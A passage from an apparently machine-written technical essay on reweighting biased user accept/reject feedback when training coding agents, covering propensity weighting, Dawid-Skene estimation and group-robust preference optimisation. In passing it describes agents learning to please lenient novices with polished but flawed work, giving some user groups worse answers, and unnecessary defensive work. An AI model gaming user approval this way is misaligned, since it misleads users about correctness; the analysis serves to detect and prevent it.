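where $w_j$ is the weight of signal $j$. Out of 1,000 signals in the example, 769 have a weight of 0.52 and 231 have a weight of 2.6. The weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to about 1,768, so the *effective sample size* is about 566.

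The true figure is lower, because Kish's formula treats the signals as independent. Repeated signals from one user share that user's habits, projects and standards. If a user sends $m$ signals and any two of them have a correlation of $\rho$, together they are worth only

$$\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent signals. With a correlation of just 0.05, a novice's 50 signals are worth about 14, and an expert's 10 are worth about 7.

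*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of the real correlation. It examined 20,574 coding-agent sessions for problems that developers objected to. The chance of such a problem was 51.9% if the previous session in the same repository had one and 33.6% if it didn't, which implies a correlation of about 0.18 between neighbouring sessions. Sessions further apart are probably less alike, and several developers may share a repository, so the correlation between one user's signals could be quite different.

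The table shows the effective size of 1,000 signals in the example, assuming the same correlation for novices and experts.

| Correlation between one user's signals | Pooled signal | Reweighted to 40% novices, 60% experts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 566 |
| 0.05 | 335 | 336 |
| 0.18 | 123 | 163 |

Reweighting appears to greatly reduce precision only if signals from the same user are independent. If they are even slightly correlated, heavy users' extra signals are mostly redundant, and giving them less weight loses no precision. At a correlation of 0.18, the reweighted estimate is more precise than the unweighted one.

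Reweighting a very small stratum makes estimates much less precise. If experts sent only 2% of the signals, restoring their share to 60% would take a weight of 30, and 1,000 independent signals would then give about as much precision as 55 unweighted ones. To avoid understating its margin of error, a company can calculate it by repeatedly resampling whole users instead of single signals. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* similarly resamples whole agent runs.

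### Weighting by the chance of a signal

*Inverse-propensity weighting* can correct for many characteristics at once without dividing users into groups. The analyst estimates each signal's *propensity*, which is the probability $e(x_j)$ that a user with characteristics $x_j$ would have left a signal at all. The weighted acceptance rate is then

$$\hat p=\frac{\sum_j a_j/e(x_j)}{\sum_j 1/e(x_j)},$$

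where $a_j$ is 1 if the user accepted the work and 0 if they rejected it. If one kind of user leaves a signal on one occasion in ten, each of their signals gets a weight of 10 and stands in for the nine occasions when such users were silent. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Bias and Debias in Recommender System*, list this among the main remedies for recommendation data in which users choose what to rate. If the analyst estimates the propensity as the share of occasions with a signal in each stratum, the result is identical to post-stratification.

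Small propensities produce huge weights, which let a handful of signals dominate. Analysts often cap these weights. *Selection Bias Correction in Retail Intelligence* (2026), for example, lowers any weight above the 95th percentile to that level. Capping reduces noise but lets some of the bias back in.

Even moderate weights may correct little if they are based on the wrong characteristics. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) examines tests of whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer, which can be misleading if they include only problems the model solved. The researchers weighted each solved problem by how likely the model was to solve one with the same number of steps. No weight was above 3.83, but the correction closed only 23% of the gap between the solved problems and all problems, or 34% with a more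 flexible estimate. Evidently, solved and unsolved problems differed in ways that the number of steps didn't capture.

Reweighting works less well when users' opinions affect whether they leave a signal. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback for Large Language Model Quality Estimation*, tested this with simulated ratings of about 10,000 real model answers. They treated GPT-4's scores as the truth, and by those scores 62.5% of the answers were good. When response rates varied only by topic, the average weighted by topic was within 0.2 percentage points of that figure. When dissatisfied users could be up to ten times as likely to respond as satisfied ones, the raw average was 36 points too low and the weighted average 25 points too low.

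More data of the same kind wouldn't show how many answers were good, because different explanations can produce the same log. Suppose 1,000 answers get 50 good ratings and 50 bad ones. Perhaps half the answers were good, and 10% of both satisfied and dissatisfied users responded. Or perhaps 80% were good, and 6.25% of satisfied users responded compared with 25% of dissatisfied ones.

Morandi and Viswanathan correct for this by assuming that satisfied users rate about 7% of answers and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to respond, with some leeway on both. When dissatisfied users could be up to ten times as likely to respond, the method reduced the error from 25 points to 8. When response rates varied only by topic, it made the estimate worse, with an error of 12.5 points, because it assumed a difference in response rates between satisfied and dissatisfied users that didn't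 exist. The average baseline rate in their simulator was also 7%, which probably made the method look better than it should in the other conditions. The typical 95% interval in their repeated trials was about 40 points wide, so the method is more useful for showing how uncertain a company should be than for choosing between two similar models.

Inverse-propensity weighting has nothing to correct when the signal is whether a user keeps an edit. Every edit then produces a signal, because silence counts as approval even if the user never opened the edit.

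### What weights cannot recover

Some groups are absent from the data, and reweighting cannot add them because they have no signals to weight. Tang, Chen and colleagues warn that their data, which include sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected from early adopters, underrepresent private projects and work inside organisations. A regression like the one in the Xbox study can guess a missing group's opinions from those of similar groups, but nobody can check the guess without finding some of the missing people.

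Feedback from people who quit is hard to replace. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of Microsoft's rollout of Claude Code and GitHub Copilot's command-line agent, found that how likely engineers were to keep using the agents varied with their earlier use of Copilot and how many pull requests they opened. A company could give extra weight to remaining users who match those who left on such measures, but those who left may have judged the agents more strictly than the matching users who stayed.

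Suppose half the experts in the example accept only 5% of flawed work and the other half accept 35%, which averages to the original 20%. If the strict half quits, the company can double the weight of the remaining experts to restore the group to 60% of the total. But the weighted acceptance rate of flawed work would be 51% instead of 42%, and the lead for correct work would shrink from 18 points to 9.

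Users who stay can also leave certain kinds of mistake unreported. Tang, Chen and colleagues point out that developers tend to complain when an agent ignores an instruction or does more than they asked, but may quietly fix a small coding error themselves. Reweighting by user type won't recover the missing complaints if every group behaves this way.

Users are hard to stratify by skill because companies seldom measure it and agents can obscure it. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), a study of 59 computer science students, coding agents masked differences in background skill. A company therefore can't safely infer that a user is an expert from the working code their agent produced.

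Imperfect labels remove much of the benefit of post-stratification. If the company in the example labelled 80% of novices and 80% of experts correctly, then gave signals labelled "novice" 40% of the weight and signals labelled "expert" 60%, flawed work would score 55%, about a third of the way from the pooled 62% to the correct 42%. Most of the error comes from novices labelled as experts, because they send 50 signals each while actual experts send 10. If the company counted each user once before combining the groups, the same faulty labels would give 41%.

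Finally, reweighting cannot correct for an error that everybody misses. A weighted average always lies between the lowest and highest rates in its strata. If every stratum accepts a flawed output more often than the correct one, the flawed output will have the higher acceptance rate under any weighting. The boundary error that nearly all participants missed in the experiment on silent defects is probably close to this case.

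### Whose standard should count

The formulas take the target population as given, but people can reasonably disagree about what it should be. One view is that experts should set the standard even for novices. A shop owner who accepts a billing script that ignores refunds would object if they understood the code, so following the expert's judgement serves the owner's own goals. It also protects the shop's customers, who receive the wrong bills but never get to accept or reject the script. Experts seem to catch more real defects, as in the experiment on silent defects, though far from all of them. Some researchers already use this standard. *ParanoiaEval* (2026), which measures unnecessary defensive work by coding agents, required its human judges to have at least five years of professional experience and to use coding agents regularly.

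One reason to give novices' feedback weight is that they have needs of their own. In the survey behind *From Prompting to Verification* (2026), experienced developers used AI to write code for more hours a week, but 46.3% of non-developers said they never coded without it. Experts can do the work another way if the agent serves them badly, but many non-developers can't. Novices may also want explanations that experts would find tedious. Beginners might need these most, since the students in *(Im)Paired Programming* were more productive with agents but understood their code less well and found it harder to extend.

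Experts also use agents for different tasks than novices do. Core developers in the pull-request study, for example, mostly gave agents documentation and tests. Their reactions to that work reveal little about how an agent should help someone building a first website. Giving experts' signals more weight would therefore also shift training towards experts' tasks.

There is also a case for leaving heavy users with more influence. Nielsen argues in *Don't Design for Average Users* that the most active users account for most of a product's value, while the median user may contribute nothing. If an agent does 1,000 jobs for one person and one job for another, most of its effects come from the first person's jobs. A company that wants to maximise the share of jobs done well should give each job equal weight, even though this gives heavy users far more influence. The argument is weaker if heavy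 users rarely check the work, because their acceptances then don't show that the jobs were done well.

Experts' judgement should count most on questions of fact, such as whether a script handles refunds or deletes records, while novices' should count most on what to build and how much to explain. A company can use both by having experts check a sample of novices' own tasks for defects and letting novices' reactions guide the rest. Reweighting the existing log can't do this, because each acceptance combines judgements about correctness and taste.

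A company can at least check whether the disagreement affects its decision by recalculating the result for each target mix that someone would defend. In the invented example, correct work wins as long as novices make up less than 73% of the target population, so people who want 20% novices and people who want 60% would choose the same output.

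## Weighting users by how well they judge, and modelling user types separately

Even a representative group of users can miss most of an agent's flaws. A company could instead weight each signal by how much it reveals about whether the work is correct. If a user accepts correct work with probability $a$ and flawed work with probability $b$, an acceptance multiplies the odds that the work is correct by $a/b$, and a rejection multiplies them by $(1-a)/(1-b)$.

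| User in the invented example | Accepts correct work | Accepts flawed work | Acceptance multiplies the odds by | Rejection multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 60% | 20% | 3 | 0.5 |
| Novice who likes polish | 60% | 75% | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| User who accepts everything | 95% | 95% | 1 | 1 |

If the agent is right 70% of the time, an expert's acceptance raises the chance that a given edit is correct to 88%. A novice's acceptance is weak evidence against the edit and lowers the chance to 65%. Acceptance by someone who accepts everything leaves it at 70%.

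When several people judge the same edit independently, their ratios multiply. One expert's acceptance and five novices' acceptances multiply the odds by 3 × 0.8⁵, or about 0.98, so together they barely change the odds. *Doubly Robust Crowdsourcing* (2019) describes this kind of rule as a weighted vote, because adding the logarithms of the ratios is equivalent to multiplying the ratios.

### Estimating judgement without an answer key

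A company doesn't know $a$ and $b$ for its users, and usually doesn't know which edits were correct either. Doctors have a similar problem when they disagree about a patient and nobody can establish who is right. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates without knowing the true answers. Their method works as follows for acceptances and rejections.

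1. Guess the chance $\gamma_i$ that each edit $i$ is correct, for example by taking the share of users who accepted it.
2. Treat those guesses as true, and calculate how often each user $j$ accepts correct and flawed work:

$$a_j=\frac{\sum_i \gamma_i A_{ij}}{\sum_i \gamma_i},\qquad b_j=\frac{\sum_i (1-\gamma_i) A_{ij}}{\sum_i (1-\gamma_i)}.$$

Here $A_{ij}$ is 1 if the user accepted the edit and 0 if they rejected it, and the sums cover only the edits that this user judged. The average of all the $\gamma_i$ gives $q$, the share of work that is correct.

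3. Use those rates to update the guess for each edit. Start from the odds $q/(1-q)$, and multiply by $a_j/b_j$ for each user who accepted the edit and by $(1-a_j)/(1-b_j)$ for each user who rejected it.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers stop changing.

The method learns from agreement among users. If several users tend to reject the same edits, it infers that those edits are flawed and that anyone who accepted them is a poor judge.

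The method can also get the answer backwards. Swapping "correct" and "flawed" fits the data equally well, but in that reversed version the novices are the good judges and an expert's acceptance divides the odds by 3. The first guess usually determines which version the method reaches. In the invented example, the pooled signal slightly favours flawed work, so starting from it would probably lead to the reversed version. It is much safer to start by counting each user once.

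The method also assumes constant behaviour and independent errors (*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing*, 2021), and agent users often break these assumptions. The Claude Code testers' behaviour wasn't constant, because their vigilance declined over a session. Errors aren't independent when one flaw is hard for everyone to see. Suppose users accept 95% of correct work and 60% of flawed work on average. Ten acceptances would then multiply the odds that an edit is correct by 99. But if the only flaw the edit might have is a boundary error that 92% of people miss, ten acceptances should multiply those odds by only about 1.4.

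An extension called GLAD, which *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes, gives each item a difficulty $\beta$ as well as giving each person an ability $\alpha$. The chance of a correct judgement is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha\beta}}.$$

This helps when people are merely unsure. But if $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both positive, the chance never falls below 50%, so the formula can't describe a flaw that fools nearly everybody.

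Companies sometimes simplify the model when they have little data on each person. *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) warns that estimating every error rate separately often overfits small datasets, and describes a version with a single accuracy per person. Using that version for acceptance data would be a mistake. If 70% of work is correct, someone who accepts 95% of both correct and incorrect work makes the right call 68% of the time. The single-accuracy version would therefore roughly double the odds that a piece of work is correct when this person accepts it, although their acceptance gives no information about whether it is. Letting similar users share error rates is a better way to reduce the data needed, as some extensions in *Truth Inference at Scale* (2019) do by grouping workers into clusters.

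### One judgement per edit

The largest obstacle is that usually only one person sees each edit. The log then gives one acceptance rate per user, which can't determine $a$, $b$ and $q$ separately. Judgments do overlap when several colleagues review the same pull request or many developers see nearly the same completion. Otherwise, a company would have to pay a panel to judge the same work.

In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) calculated how well a single comparison can reveal whether its label has been reversed, so that the data show the worse answer as the preferred one. Suppose reliable people would choose the better answer 80% of the time, and reversed labels are as common as honest ones. Then even a method that knows people's true preferences will misclassify 20% of the labels. A method could find every reversed label among a million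 comparisons only if the odds of a reliable person choosing the better answer were over a million to one in each.

Their own, less ambitious method gives each comparison a weight between 0 and 1. A weight of 1 keeps the label as given, ½ ignores it and 0 reverses it. Training alternates between updating the model and lowering the weights of labels that the model strongly contradicts. As the share of flipped labels rose from 10% to 30%, the trained model's win rate didn't fall, and the model beat one trained by the standard method on clean labels.

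The result is impressive for scattered errors, but it depends on most labels being reliable. If novices who prefer polish supply 77% of the signals, the model will first learn that preference. The experts' objections will then look like errors, and the method may reverse them.

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, had several judgements per comparison, so they could apply Dawid and Skene's method directly. They used it to infer the preferred answer in each comparison, then gave more weight in training to comparisons on which reliable annotators agreed. The win rate on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for answer length, rose in all 12 combinations of two models, two datasets and three training methods. With direct preference optimisation, it rose by between one and three percentage points.

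Applied to accepts and rejections, their reliability score is

$$\frac{a+(1-b)}{2},$$

which equals half of one plus the user's discernment. The experts in the example would score 0.70, the users who accept everything 0.50 and the novices 0.43. Huang and colleagues weight votes in proportion to this score when they measure agreement, so a user with no discernment would keep 71% of an expert's weight. For product logs, a weight that falls to zero at a score of 0.50 would make more sense.

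Annotators who had labelled very few comparisons sometimes got extremely low scores because the estimates were unstable. A company using individual scores could therefore give less weight to the people who use its product least. Huang and colleagues also found very few public datasets with several judgements per item, and one of the two they used didn't identify the annotators.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) suggests scoring annotators by their own consistency, such as whether they give the same answer when the question is framed differently. This method doesn't require annotators to judge the same items, or a known right answer. However, it would also score someone who accepts everything as perfectly consistent.

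### Where the right answers could come from

A company can avoid much of this guesswork if it has independent evidence of which edits were correct. Automated tests are the cheapest source, but scoring users against them can penalise the best judges. Suppose a quarter of the work that passes the tests has a defect they miss. A programmer who accepts all the sound work but catches 57% of these defects, like the advanced group in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, accepts 86% of the work that passes. A beginner who catches 17% accepts 96%. If the company treats all work that passes as correct, the beginner will seem to recognise good work more reliably.

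Later reverts can expose flaws that the tests missed, but only if somebody notices the flaws. People also revert sound code because they have changed their minds. Flawed code can survive because nobody checks it. If a user accepts every edit and never looks at the code again, judging them by whether the code survives will make nearly all of their acceptances look correct. It is safer to grade users by outcomes that other people produce, such as a colleague's review or a customer's bug report traced back to the edit.

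Such outcomes may take weeks to appear, which is too slow for a company that retrains its agent several times a day. The delay matters less for grading users, because the company can estimate each group's $a$ and $b$ from last month's outcomes and apply them to today's clicks. This works as long as the group's judgement and the agent's mistakes haven't changed much, but training can change the mistakes, as it did in the study by Wen and colleagues.

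The most direct option is for experts to audit a random sample of edits, including ones that users rejected. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used 400 human-labelled items as the starting point for a Dawid-Skene estimate based on two AI classifiers. Audits could provide a similar starting point for estimating users' judgement, which would steer the estimate away from the mirror image.

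If 70% of edits were correct, auditing 400 edits from 400 different users would measure a group's discernment with a standard error of about 5 points, which is small enough to clearly distinguish the experts' 40 points from the novices' −15. If each edit took half an hour to check, the audit would take 200 hours of expert time per group, and the company would have to repeat it as the agent changed.

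Auditors also miss flaws. If they missed 43% of flawed work at random, the experts' discernment would measure 34 points instead of 40, a tolerable error. But if they miss the same flaws as the users, the audit will count that work as correct and credit the users who accepted it with good judgment.

### From judgement to reward

Once a company has estimates of $a$ and $b$, it can correct the reward itself:

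$$r=\frac{A-b}{a-b},$$

where $A$ is 1 for an acceptance and 0 for a rejection. On average, $r$ is 1 for correct work and 0 for flawed work, whoever the user is. This also removes the effect of leniency on an agent's choice between acting and staying silent.

*Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) applied a correction for flipped rewards to a reinforcement learning method that compares groups of answers. The correction raised accuracy by up to 6.7 percentage points on maths tasks and 1.5 on coding tasks. The errors came from reward models. Errors in users' clicks may be harder to correct because their rates vary by person, task and time of day.

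For an expert in the example, the corrected reward is 2 for an acceptance and −0.5 for a rejection. For a novice, it is −1.67 for an acceptance and 5 for a rejection. The variance of a novice's corrected signal is seven or eight times that of an expert's, so the novice's signal should get correspondingly less weight. For users who accept everything, $a-b$ is zero and the formula is undefined, so the company has to drop their signals.

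It would be unwise to penalise the agent whenever a novice accepts its work, even though the formula implies doing so. Novices also accept work because it is well explained or does what they asked, and the agent would learn to avoid those qualities along with the misleading polish. Giving novices' acceptances no weight on questions of correctness would lose a little information but avoid that harm.

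### Training for the worst-served group

Instead of grading users, a company can keep groups apart in training and try to serve each of them acceptably. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, train a model $\pi$ to minimise the loss of whichever group $g$ it currently serves worst:

$$\min_\pi\;\max_g\;L_g(\pi),$$

where $L_g$ is the loss of direct preference optimisation, or a similar method, on that group's data. During training, groups with a higher accumulated loss gain weight. Unlike the robust training that Hashimoto and colleagues proposed, this method needs to know who belongs to which group.

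Robust training can help even when correcting for volume doesn't. In one simulation, two groups had different preferences but supplied equal amounts of data, so weighting by group size changed nothing, but robust training reduced the worst-served group's loss. In another test, Ramesh and colleagues trained Gemma-2B on the most popular survey answers in Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. The robust version did better for the worst-served country and narrowed the gap between countries.

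Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, don't need group labels, but they do need to know which user made each choice. They start with several reward models and assign each user to the one that best explains that user's choices. They then retrain each reward model on its assigned users, and repeat. In their experiments, GPT-4 played 60 users with two different tastes, and this procedure sorted every user correctly after four rounds. The final model maximises the reward of the worst-off group:

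$$\max_\pi\;\min_u\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_u(y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where $r_u$ is group $u$'s reward and the last term is the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model.

A single reward model did badly by comparison. With groups of equal size, it predicted one group's choices 67% of the time and the other's 70%. When the first group was ten times as large, it predicted the larger group's choices 72% of the time and the smaller group's 42%, which is worse than guessing. In the corresponding test of the language models, judged by the smaller group's standard, the worst-off-group method beat the base model 60% of the time, compared with 45% for a model trained on the ten-to-one mix. Each comparison used only 50 prompts, so the figures are imprecise, but the smaller group gained in all three pairs of groups tested.

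The preferences in both studies were matters of opinion or taste. Applying these methods to a group that can't recognise flaws is riskier. In the invented example, an agent trained for the worst-off group would deliver correct work, because experts are the least satisfied group when the work is flawed. But if the experts' judgement improved, so that they accepted correct work 80% of the time instead of 60%, novices would be the worse-off group whenever the work was correct. An agent maximising the lower acceptance rate would then deliver flawed work 27% of the time. Leniency matters here because the method compares acceptance levels between groups, whereas a company choosing one output for everybody compares only how much each group's acceptance differs between correct and flawed work.

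Noise can do even more damage. Suppose one group has clear, sensible preferences, another clicks at random, and the agent must treat them alike. Any preference the agent learns will fit the random clicks worse than no preference at all, so the random clickers become the worst-served group. The best way to protect them under Ramesh and colleagues' objective is then to learn nothing from either group.

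Newer work recognises versions of this problem. *STaR-DRO* (2026) warns that reweighting across all groups can amplify noise, especially in preference data with few observations per group, and gives extra weight only to groups with unusually high losses. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) finds standard worst-case methods too conservative. Ramesh and colleagues concede that their own method may also be too conservative, and offer a setting that trades worst-group performance against average performance.

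*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows that the design of a group-robust method affects how well it works. On maths problems, ordinary training got 33.9% right in the worst group. A simple group-robust method raised this to 37.7% but concentrated on about 12 groups, while a version that corrected for noisy estimates spread training over about 24 and reached 39.6%. However, these problems had checkable answers, so a high loss meant that the model was failing. With users, a high loss may only mean that they are hard to predict.

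### Telling the model who is asking

Ramesh and colleagues also add a description of the group to each prompt, so the model can learn to behave differently for each. This solves the problem of random clickers, because the model can ignore their clicks without ignoring anyone else's. But as in the earlier theory, an agent that is told the user's group could learn to give novices flawed work and careless users whatever is easiest to produce. Neither Ramesh and colleagues nor Chakraborty and colleagues tested groups that preferred or overlooked wrong answers, so their results don't show how often this would happen.

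A company can still use information about who is judging without giving novices less accurate answers. It can train the reward model on data that records who made each judgement, then score correctness for every user as if an expert were judging. Novices' preferences would still count for things like how much to explain. If a company uses Chakraborty and colleagues' clusters, it can first test each cluster's reward model on pairs of known correct and flawed work. If the model scores the flawed version higher, that cluster shouldn't influence what the agent treats as correct.

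### Testing with simulated users before release

However a company weights its users, a pooled A/B test can miss harm to one type of user. *SWE-JOURNEY* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests each type separately. It uses 30 long programming tasks, with a language model playing four kinds of user based on patterns in the sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected. When the simulated user judged a stage of the project finished, the researchers ran hidden tests of the features requested in that stage, and they tested everything again at the end. The table shows averages for 13 coding models.

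| Simulated user | Feature tests passed when the user thought a stage was done | Feature tests passed at the end | Existing features still working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-coder | 20.2% | 23.0% | 84.6% |
| Product manager | 26.5% | 30.5% | 85.8% |
| Developer new to the project | 28.6% | 35.6% | 88.2% |
| Software architect | 78.1% | 78.5% | 97.5% |

When a simulated non-coder was satisfied, the work still failed about four fifths of its tests. A log of user satisfaction would count that work as a success. The same models did far better with the architect, so they were capable of most of the work.

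Poor judgement explains only part of the gap, because the users also gave different instructions. The architect agreed on the approach beforehand and checked the results systematically, while the non-coder checked nothing and changed goals midway. When the models got all the requirements at the start, with no further conversation, they did better than with the three weaker users but worse than with the architect.

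Deng and colleagues say that their users don't isolate the effect of expertise or reflect how common each type is. They based the non-coder on only 27 logged sessions and deliberately made this user less cooperative than the data suggested. The table therefore reports a stress test and doesn't show that real non-coders get a quarter of what they ask for.

It could still help compare an agent before and after training on user reactions. If simulated non-coders declare more stages finished after training but the agent's work doesn't pass more tests, the agent has probably become better at satisfying them without becoming better at the task.

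Kim and colleagues found that the best model can depend on the type of user. They built simulated users from recorded sessions and replayed 58 tasks with five models. GPT-6 Sol ranked first and Claude Opus 5.5 third when users gave detailed opening requests, but their order reversed when the requests were brief. Each model attempted each task only once, so the exact ranks could easily change. Still, a company that tested only with detailed requests might choose the wrong model for users who explain little at first.

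Their study also gives the best indication of how realistic simulated users are. A judge model scored the simulated replies for similarity to what the real users had written, and the average was 53 out of 100. When the simulator had to write three replies in a row, the score fell to 45. In a separate study, 16 people reviewed replays of their own sessions. They marked 49% of the simulated replies as sounding like them, 38% as partly like them and 13% as unlike them.

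The simulated users reacted sensibly to changes in the agent. Kim and colleagues replayed each session with two agents, one that repeated the actions the real user had objected to and one that avoided them. The agent that avoided them won 66% of the comparisons, counting ties as half a win. With three other simulators, the results were consistent with chance.

Both simulators may notice flaws that the people they represent would miss, which makes them less useful for testing how an agent treats careless users. In about half of the replays, Kim and colleagues' simulator asked for work that the real user had never requested, such as reviewing the changes or running the checks again. It also reads every action the agent takes and every result, which a real user may only skim. Deng and colleagues' simulator has tools for inspecting the code and running tests, so it must act as if it knows less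 than it does when it plays a non-coder. Kim and colleagues' simulator also treats anything the recorded user didn't object to as accepted, so it can treat something that user overlooked as a standard that the new agent should meet.

A company could use experiments with real people, such as the one on silent defects, to make its simulated novices more careless. It could plant similar flaws in a test project and have the simulated novices overlook them as often as real beginners did. It could then check whether the agent finds and repairs flaws that the user is unlikely to complain about.
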